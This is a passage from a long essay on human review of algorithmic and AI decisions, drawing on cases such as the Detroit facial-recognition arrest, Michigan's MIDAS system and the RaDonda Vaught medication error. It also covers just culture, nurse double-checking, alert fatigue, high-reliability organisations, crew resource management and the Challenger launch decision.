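Green illustrates this blame with a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system at all.

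The 96% error rate can support either side. A detective who knows that 24 of every 25 matches are wrong has good reason to check, so the people on the case failed badly. But their superiors had also arranged the work so that they were bound to keep getting wrong matches.

Green thinks his second premise would hold even if people became good at oversight, because a competent reviewer makes it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use a system at all. That is convincing for systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate, as he believes police facial recognition would be. It is less convincing for software whose only fault is making mistakes, because the public would be right to feel reassured if reviewers caught those mistakes.

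Green's remedy puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would then consider this justification and could reject it. Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to stop treating it as a reason to adopt a system until somebody has tested whether the review works.

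### An experiment on both premises

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an experiment relevant to both halves of this argument. They asked 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with details such as the student's favourite subject and family background, and earned more for accurate predictions.

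Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and used only human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's. One group had to submit each estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

| | Had to submit the estimate | Could change it |
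|---|---|---|
| Participants | 108 | 184 |
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

The chance to correct the advice made people keener on the algorithm and more confident in the result. But they stuck more closely to its estimates than to the nearly identical human ones, and their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change estimates with large errors, and changed them by less when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude in a summary for the Oxford Business Law Blog that the participants failed as an emergency brake.

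The first result modestly supports Green's second premise. The participants were choosing between two advisers of equal quality, so a shift of 7 percentage points doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad system because they could correct it. Their opinions are stronger evidence, since the vast majority said that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions, even though they had just done it badly themselves.

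The accuracy result is weaker evidence about reviewers in general, because the task gave participants so little to work with. They saw only the profile, they were judging students in a foreign school system, and they got no feedback on how they were doing. A model's estimate is probably least accurate when a student did much better or worse than the profile suggests, and someone who sees only the profile can't notice that. A clinician who can open the patient's records or phone the doctor has a better chance of catching an error.

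### What the person is there to do

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine and complain that lawmakers rarely say which ones they have in mind.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and fit the output to the individual case |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
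| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect by having a human involved |
| Accountability | Carry the legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

One person can have several of these roles at once. The clinician who signs a refusal of treatment in WISeR may be there both to correct the software and to give the patient a reason. If she approves everything the software recommends, she isn't correcting it, but she may still give the patient a reason, and her review still makes refusals take longer.

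Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, as a doctor may when software only makes a suggestion. Without these, she is what Elish and Tim Hwang call a *liability sponge*, someone who is held responsible for outcomes she couldn't affect. She becomes a moral crumple zone if taking the blame also protects somebody else, such as the company that designed the system.

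### Useless, or badly placed?

Some evidence from Michigan suggests that human reviewers do reduce errors. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part.

This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest. Wrongly accusing 44 people in every hundred is also a poor result for an agency with human reviewers. Still, the gap is very large, and the reviewers probably explain part of it.

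Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which supports the same conclusion. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the combination brought gains where the AI alone had not outperformed the people. A reviewer can therefore help when she knows something the system doesn't. The critics have shown that organisations often use reviewers who lack such knowledge, but that is a fault in how organisations place reviewers and doesn't justify leaving them out everywhere.

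### Who answers if the reviewer goes?

MIDAS also shows what can happen without a human reviewer. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it accused them of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee had approved any of this, so the state had no employee to blame. The state itself was still answerable, but the victims had to go to court to get an answer, and by then their money was gone. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to have a human involved in every finding of fraud.

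Defenders of individual responsibility fear that people will hand hard decisions to software to escape blame. Crootof and colleagues quote one defender, Rebecca Krystosek, who writes that "legal liability should not be avoidable merely because an algorithm caused the harm". This principle is hard to dispute, but it applies at least as much to the employer who bought the algorithm as to the employee who clicked "approve".

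Elish's own paper supports their worry that shared responsibility gets lost. It cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands": so many programmers and executives had a part in the Therac-25 that it was hard to say which of them was responsible. Elish also agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society as a person can. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

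Blaming one person also doesn't have to excuse another. A court could find both that the Uber driver should have watched the road and that Uber should have left the car's automatic emergency braking on. Elish's cases show that the press and police tend to stop once they have blamed the operator. That justifies investigating people higher up, but it is a weak reason to excuse a driver who wasn't looking.

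The two sides are closer in principle than they sound. Careful defenders would punish only a reviewer who had the time, knowledge and authority to refuse, which is nearly the same test Crootof and colleagues use. The two sides disagree about how many reviewers pass that test and who should have to prove that a reviewer does.

Htin would make the companies prove it. He starts from a formula that American courts use to judge negligence, under which somebody is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. If an error has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, a precaution that prevents it is worth up to $1,000, and skipping a cheaper one is negligent. But if a hospital buys software because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, a doctor can't verify its findings however much the hospital spends. Then either nobody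 is negligent under the formula or, as Htin fears, courts reason backwards from the accident and decide that somebody must have been careless.

He therefore looks for precautions that somebody could actually take. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do, or without training them on how the system fails. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed it had followed a recognised safety standard. The deployer and developer would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, also argues for moving liability away from the humans in the loop and criticises the contracts that AI companies use to limit what they owe.

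If only the developer had to pay, users would bear none of the harm, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model such users stop checking. Htin partly avoids this problem, because the deployer would still be liable for a review that was never likely to work.

The weak point in his plan is the proof he accepts. A developer could defend itself with documents showing that it had followed a standard such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Texas already protects developers who follow such a standard. But evidence that a company went through the right steps doesn't show that a clinician with thirty files left will notice a bad refusal. Under Green's rules, an agency would have to test that with its own staff before using the system.

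## What patient-safety research says about blame and checking

Hospitals were debating blame for medical errors long before they used AI. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is often the last of several people who could have prevented the mistake, and a reviewer of AI outputs may be in the same position. Researchers have studied what happens when hospitals punish the nurse, and whether having a colleague check the nurse's work catches such mistakes.

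### From persons to systems

The psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of explaining an error. *It is time to talk about people* describes them as the *person approach*, which blames whoever was closest to the error, and the *system approach*, which looks for everything that contributed to it. Reason thought that even the best organisations should expect people to make mistakes. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises his argument and adds that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, but makes it harder to find the conditions that will lead the next person to make the same mistake.

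Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as a pharmacist's review or a warning label, and each has holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that these holes open and close at random, and that a patient is harmed when they line up. A reviewer of AI outputs is one of these barriers. The provider's testing comes before her review and an appeal may follow it, so an error that harms somebody has usually got past other people as well.

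The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* brought the system approach to a wide audience. It estimated that medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year, too many to blame easily on a few careless people.

### Just culture

*Just culture*, which the safety consultant David Marx did much to popularise, reserves punishment for people who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, such as a nurse who comes to work drunk. This addresses the concern that the system approach excuses everybody. Just culture sorts unsafe acts into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness, and *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* describes the usual response to each.

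Suppose an AI wrongly recommends refusing a patient treatment, and a clinician approves the recommendation. Her employer's response would depend on how she came to approve it.

| Category | What the clinician did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Read the patient's records but misread a date | Redesign the screen or the task |
| At-risk behaviour | Skimmed the records, as her colleagues do, because the software is rarely wrong | Coach her, and find out why everybody skims |
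| Recklessness | Approved forty refusals unopened, after a warning that the software was misreading scans | Consider discipline |

The harm to the patient is the same in every row. A clinician who approves forty refusals without opening the files is reckless even if all forty turn out to be right.

Reducing blame without changing anything else could make review worse. In the earlier model, halving all blame cuts the reviewer's penalty for a wrong approval from 10 to 5 and for a wrong challenge from 5 to 2.5. She then checks only if more than 8.3% of outputs are wrong, instead of 3.7%, and her challenge threshold rises from 40% to 47%.

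Just culture is more selective. Suppose her employer still gives her the full penalty of 10 for approving a wrong output without checking it, or despite her doubts, but a penalty of only 2 if she checked properly and missed the error. She would then check whenever more than 2.3% of outputs are wrong. Dropping the penalty for contradicting a correct AI would lower her challenge threshold too, as in the earlier example. This works only if her employer knows what she did and what she suspected, and a log of her opening the file doesn't prove that she read it.

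People also disagree about which category an act belongs in. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed comic-style films of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including doctors, nurses, managers, journalists and patient representatives. The participants' classifications matched the researchers' 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless acts, at 67.4%.

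The researchers settled their classification by consensus, so a viewer who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong. But the result is worrying for a reviewer who skims, because one manager might coach her and another might fire her, and both could say they were following the same policy. The researchers also left out any film in which the patient died, so that the outcome wouldn't sway people's judgement of the act. Real cases may therefore be even harder to judge fairly.

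### Why good units report more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team studying medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that detected error rates across eight units were instead higher where nurses thought more highly of their manager and their unit. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

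Edmondson had another researcher, who did not know her findings, interview and observe the staff. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described documenting a mistake as natural and normal. Other units were more punitive, and Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after an error. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

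Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors went unreported in each. Some of the tenfold gap could come from real differences in the work or the patients. But the interviews are good reason to doubt that the units with the fewest recorded errors were the safest.

The same doubt applies when a company counts how often its reviewers challenge an AI. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. In the first office, reviewers notice 30 of the errors and challenge 27. In the second, they notice 20 but challenge only 4, because their manager dislikes delays. An executive who sees only the challenges might conclude that the AI made nearly seven times as many errors in the first office.

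A third office might also record 4 challenges because only 4 of its outputs were wrong and its reviewers caught them all. The company can't distinguish these offices by their counts. It would need people with no reason to protect the original reviewer to re-examine a sample of approved outputs. Until then, if it rewards the office with the fewest challenges or incident reports, it may be rewarding the one where people are most afraid.

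### The RaDonda Vaught case

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, needed a scan. She was recovering from a brain bleed and would soon go home. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed, and a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from a computerised medication cabinet.

According to the federal inspectors' report, CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the order reached the system at 2:47 pm, a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and Vaught took out vecuronium at 2:59. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles people need to breathe.

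The nurse had typed "VE", for Versed, but she should have searched for the drug's generic name, midazolam, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. When Versed didn't appear, she used a function that gives nurses access to many more drugs without waiting for a pharmacist. Hospitals call this an override, but *bypass* is clearer here because the function gets around a safeguard rather than replacing an AI's answer. A red box warned that the function was for urgent orders. She typed "VE" again, and the cabinet displayed vecuronium.

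Vaught told investigators she took the first drug on the list. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but didn't recheck the name. Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder, and the vecuronium vial had a red warning on top. She injected Murphey and left her for the scan without watching for a reaction. Staff called an emergency team at 3:29. When another nurse showed Vaught the vial, she went straight back to the room and told the doctors it was her mistake. Murphey died the next day.

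Vanderbilt fired Vaught about a week later. The law required the hospital to report the error to regulators, but it didn't, and it told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. It also reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death in public. An anonymous tip brought inspectors to the hospital months later. CMS found that the hospital had no guidance on monitoring patients after high-risk drugs and hadn't done enough to prevent a repeat of the error.

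Vaught said that nurses bypassed the cabinet every day. *Former Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught found guilty in woman's death* (CBS News, 2022) reports testimony from Leanna Craft, the nurse educator on her unit, that nurses commonly did this at the time and that a recent change to the hospital's records system had slowed the cabinets down. The imaging area also had no scanner to match the drug to the patient's wristband. The hospital's medication safety officer replied that the cabinet problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death.

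The pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes before Vaught used the bypass, so she could probably have got it the normal way by searching for midazolam. Delays may explain why nurses routinely used the bypass, but they don't seem to explain why she needed it that afternoon.

Prosecutors treated the bypass as a reckless act. In March 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*, 2022). She had already lost her nursing licence. The judge gave her three years of probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*).

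A state investigator testified that health officials thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital received no punishment for the error. Like the safety driver in the Uber crash, Vaught had made a serious mistake of her own, and the authorities prosecuted only her.

Under just culture, she made a human error when she picked the wrong drug from a list, while using the bypass for a routine sedative was at-risk behaviour that her colleagues apparently shared. Her failure to read the label is harder to excuse. She told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted", which is different from knowingly taking the risk. If the jury was right that she wasn't reckless, the just-culture response would be coaching and a safer cabinet, though the criminal law could still punish her for negligence.

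### What staff learn about reporting

Vaught admitted the error at once, which is what hospitals ask nurses to do. The American Nurses Association said the verdict criminalised honest reporting. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at an American teaching hospital after the verdict for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024). All eight thought the publicity might discourage people from reporting mistakes promptly. Some said hospitals had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

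Others had become more cautious in ways that could harm patients. Some nurses would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed treatment. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse who spoke to KFF Health News, said she would no longer use the cabinet bypass for anything beyond basic saline.

Vaught's bypass left a record, and prosecutors used it against her. A reviewer who overrides an AI also leaves a record of departing from the system, while one who approves its output appears to have followed the procedure. Reviewers who draw the same lesson as Collins may stop overriding the AI even when they should.

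The interviews are weak evidence about how much reporting fell, because the researchers recruited only a few volunteers from one hospital soon after the trial and had no count of reports from before and after it. But fear of blame is common elsewhere. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 53% agreed that they would rather not report a medication error than be blamed for it, while 45% disagreed.

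In 2024, Kentucky became the first US state to respond to such fears with a law that protects health workers from criminal prosecution for unintentional errors. The law makes an exception for deliberate or malicious harm. A nurse may also fear being fired, which the law doesn't prevent.

Another response is to change the cabinet, which doesn't depend on anybody's courage. Vanderbilt stopped nurses from getting vecuronium through the bypass, and later made them type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, available through the bypass because it judged a delay in an emergency to be more dangerous. In its *Call to action*, the safety organisation ECRI supports cabinets that require five letters in a search. Somebody looking for Versed would then type "VERSE", which doesn't match vecuronium.

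### Who answers to the patient?

Murphey's son told the court that his mother would have forgiven Vaught, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence. A widower may not be satisfied to hear that several safeguards failed at once. He can reasonably want somebody to admit what happened and bear some consequence for it.

The hospital's conduct strengthens this objection to just culture. If nurses are spared punishment because the system failed, the people who run the system should have to explain the failure, but Vanderbilt kept the error from the public. A policy that protects staff but lets their employer hide mistakes would leave patients worse off than the named-reviewer view does, since that view at least gives them somebody to question. Lorenzo and colleagues say that after an accident an organisation should, among other things, acknowledge the harm and restore trust. For a patient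 whose treatment an AI wrongly helped to refuse, that would mean an explanation from the company, whatever it decides about the clinician.

Supporters of just culture also have little proof that it prevents harm. Surveys can show that nurses feel safer reporting errors, and Edmondson's study suggests that nurses who feel safer report more of them. Neither shows that fewer patients get the wrong drug, because a hospital could collect honest reports without changing how it stores drugs.

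Recent studies of clinical AI, mostly based on interviews, have found similar worries about blame. Most participants in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a study of UK health workers, thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for what happens to patients. One doctor asked how much of the blame should fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable, as the "clinician of record", for following a bad recommendation.

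*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, is closer to Reason's view. It traces bad AI-supported decisions to the model, its data, the workflow, the screen and the human oversight, and concludes that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. This is a sensible list for an investigator, but the interviews suggest that clinicians expect investigations to find them responsible. None of these studies measured whether a just culture gets more AI errors reported.

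### When two nurses check the same drug

A reviewer who doesn't fear blame may still check badly. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them, which lets researchers study human checking without any AI.

A second check is most valuable if it is independent. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 AI outputs were wrong and the reviewer missed 20 of them. A second reviewer who is equally good and misses errors independently of the first would let only 8 of those 20 through. If the second reviewer trusts the first and agrees with every decision, the organisation has paid for two reviews and all 20 errors still get through.

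In a study that Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published in 2021, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

| What happened when the rules required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

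In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she has calculated. A hospital that looked only for two signatures would have thought its nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule. Where double-checks were required, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that didn't. Nearly all of these checks were primed, so the study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work.

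When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Something may have looked odd to them, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful. Either way, checks that nurses had a reason to make seem to have been more useful than checks required by the rules.

Other studies don't settle whether double-checking works. A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found only three good-quality studies, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did it. Nurses made the required checks for anywhere from about half to nearly all doses.

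Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether double-checking is effective, so *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes too far in citing their review as showing that it isn't. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per thousand medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, a hospital would need about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one error. That might be worthwhile for a drug that can kill, but probably not for a mild painkiller.

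In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. The other 15 errors were apparently missed because the check didn't cover the step where they occurred.

Health workers in the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors* completed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. They still spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight planted errors and hazards, but only 55% caught an incorrect form or strength of the drug.

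Zhao and colleagues list practical reasons why nurses cut the check short: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some nurses deliberately skip it when the risk seems low or they trust the person who prepared the drug. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and each of the two nurses doing the check may rely on the other to be careful. That reliance supports the argument for a named reviewer.

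Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks mainly for higher-risk situations, and providing enough staff and time for nurses to do them independently. Reminders, training and barcode tracking improved compliance in some hospitals, but few studies evaluated them well. Better compliance does little good if the added checks are primed.

Most human review of AI is a primed check, because the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming her own. An organisation could make her check independent by using *cognitive forcing*, in which she records her own judgement first. That takes longer, and the nurses' experience suggests that people will skip it when they are busy unless somebody gives them the time.

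### Dismissing warnings

Doctors often ignore software warnings, which seems at first to contradict the idea that people approve whatever a computer recommends. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of the safety alerts they received while prescribing drugs.

A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because many alerts aren't useful. Suppose 2 alerts in every 100 point to a real danger and each alert takes 15 seconds to read properly. A doctor who reads all 100 spends 25 minutes to find two problems. If she dismisses them all unread, she is right 98 times, but she misses both real dangers, which may be fatal to a patient.

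A reviewer whose AI is wrong 2% of the time is in the same position as the doctor. If she approves everything, she will be right 98 times out of 100. Although the doctor's quick response is to reject the computer's advice and hers is to accept it, both have learned that the quick response is usually correct, and it lets them get on with their work.

One nurse told Dekeseredy and colleagues that there were so many alarms and reminders that they no longer meant anything. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* describes a similar problem with automated dispensing cabinets (ADCs), citing a finding by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices that health workers too often treat overrides as routine, even though an override skips the pharmacist's review.

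A company worried about rubber-stamping might ask reviewers to tick a box confirming that they have checked each AI output. But a reviewer who sees the box a hundred times a day and almost never finds anything wrong will probably learn to tick it without checking.

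## How high-reliability organisations try to make challenge easy

Some organisations that do dangerous work want junior staff to object even when their doubts are small, so they try to make objecting easy. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began to study organisations that had fewer serious accidents than would be expected from the work they did. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three: American air traffic control, the power grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

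The carriers surprised the researchers most. A mostly young crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and live weapons, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. During flight operations, the researchers found people of different ranks bargaining and checking one another's work, rather than the strict, formal command they had expected.

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier stops by catching a cable, and the crew has to set the ship's four arresting engines for the jet's weight each time. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear off the plane's hook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people listen for anything unusual as the crew call out the settings. The USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.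 But the Navy didn't document errors that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell whether the listeners had caught hundreds of mistakes or hardly any.

### Five principles

The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the Berkeley group, and he and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced its findings to five principles. Their book, *Managing the Unexpected*, recommends these principles to ordinary companies. Weick and Sutcliffe didn't have AI in mind, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

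| Principle | What it asks of an organisation | What it would require of an AI review step |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small lapses as signs of bigger trouble | Investigate the errors reviewers catch, as well as those that do harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for evidence against the first explanation | Show the reviewer the records behind the AI's answer, and not only a score |
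| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening on the front line | Have managers watch reviews and learn how long a proper check takes |
| Commitment to resilience | Contain errors and recover from them | Make approved outputs easy to reverse, and keep staff able to work without the AI |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | Let a clinician who knows the condition overrule her manager as well as the AI |

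*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick, 2007) uses a fire that went wrong to illustrate high-reliability organisations. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a small fire to burn off dry vegetation before it could feed a larger one. The fire burned faster than they expected. At three in the morning, the man in charge asked for a fresh crew, and the dispatcher told him to wait until a supervisor came in at seven. When he got through again, the dispatcher asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire, because otherwise no crew could go. He replied that he was trying to prevent one. The new crew arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped two hours later. High winds then drove it into the town of Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

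An AI review procedure has the same fault if a clinician must declare the output wrong before she can get a second opinion, because she needs help most when she isn't sure.

The fire also shows a risk in deferring to experts. Paul Gleason, a renowned American firefighter, was on the scene, and Weick thinks others may have watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would notice any problem. Reviewers may come to trust an AI with a good record in the same way. The principle of deferring to experts also doesn't settle who the expert is when the AI predicts better than its reviewer.

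### Who may stop the flight deck

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations at once if he sees danger. Rochlin and colleagues report that his superiors may criticise his judgement afterwards but won't penalise him for being wrong, and often congratulate him in public if he was right. "Every person can save the boat," said a carrier captain quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

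The rule combines an amnesty with a reward, and the earlier model of the reviewer's choice helps to separate their effects. Removing the penalty for contradicting a correct AI lowered her challenge threshold from 40% to 25%. If she also receives praise worth 3 units to her for each correct challenge, the threshold falls to 20%. Praise would lead her to check once 2.8% of outputs were wrong, instead of 3.7%, but in the simple checking formula an amnesty for mistaken challenges does not change when she checks.

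*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes the best-known example of such praise. A sailor reported that he had lost a tool, and the ship stopped all flying because a jet engine can suck in a loose tool and destroy itself. His superiors commended him. Weick tells a similar story in *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu. After a test missile went out of control, an engineer admitted to the rocket scientist Wernher von Braun that he might have short-circuited it. Von Braun sent him champagne. The engineer was right, and his admission saved an expensive redesign.

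These are anecdotes, and people probably retell them because such generosity is unusual. *Mech*, a Naval Safety Center magazine, also tells Navy maintainers that the crime is failing to report a lost tool, not losing it. But in FOD News' *Shedding Some Light on FOD*, an airman recalls borrowing a flashlight and leaving it in his helmet bag overnight. When its owner noticed it was missing, the search put two aircraft out of action for hours. The airman met open hostility, and the unit held the owner responsible for losing the flashlight. Others on the base may well have hesitated to report a missing tool after that.

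A duty to object can also fail when the captain makes the mistake. In February 2001, the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship near Hawaii, and nine people on the ship died. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, points out that the sonar operator and another technician never questioned their captain's actions, though their job descriptions required them to. It argues that the crew went from high to low reliability within hours.

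Sailors may also find it easier to stop a landing than to challenge a plan. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready. On one carrier they followed, the Navy cut two weeks of training before deployment to save money, so the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise, at visibly greater risk. A reviewer can be in a similar position if she can reject any single output but has no way to object that the system isn't fit for use.

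### Training crews to object

Airlines had to get captains to listen and junior crew to press their concerns. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. As the KLM captain began his take-off, his flight engineer asked whether the other plane had left the runway. The captain answered that it had, and the engineer let the matter drop. The following year, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. His crew had mentioned the fuel but hadn't made him understand how urgent it was.

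After the Portland crash, American investigators recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and a more participative style for captains. United introduced a programme in 1981, and the approach became known as *crew resource management*. Juniors practise escalating from a question to a clear statement of the danger, then to a demand for action. Captains learn to invite objections and treat them as part of the job. Training both matters because juniors can object more easily when the captain expects it and doesn't take it as an insult.

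*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. People generally liked the training, and their attitudes and behaviour tended to improve, often in simulators. The studies couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Airline accidents are too rare to provide a good test, according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999). That paper also found that some pilots rejected the training and that its effect on attitudes faded. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that people can learn to speak up, but much weaker evidence that this prevents crashes.

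A separate scheme makes it easier to admit a mistake afterwards. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same error in the same place, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

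The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report safety incidents in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports because pilots were wary of confessing to the regulator. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the fine or licence suspension. It may still record the violation, and it offers no protection for accidents or crimes.

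The system has collected well over a million reports, so the protection seems to encourage people to file them. But pilots have the strongest reason to file when they suspect that an inspector noticed their mistake. The reports, like the nursing units' error counts, therefore can't show how common an error is or whether the scheme has reduced it.

A scheme like this would protect a reviewer of AI outputs who admitted she had approved something wrong. It wouldn't make it easier for her to object before approving it. Other reviewers could still learn from such admissions what kinds of error to look for, and they might correct their beliefs about how often the AI is wrong.

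### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger's last launch shows what happens when an organisation makes it very hard to object. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA on a conference call that they were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. The forecast was for a freezing night, and O-rings take longer to seal a joint when they are cold. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

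NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the disaster that the engineers usually had to show a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove it wasn't. A joint leaked the next morning, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

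Asking for proof pushes the challenge threshold towards 100%. The engineers were far from certain, because hot gas had got past the seals on a flight at 75°F as well as on the coldest flight, which seemed to weaken the argument that cold was to blame.

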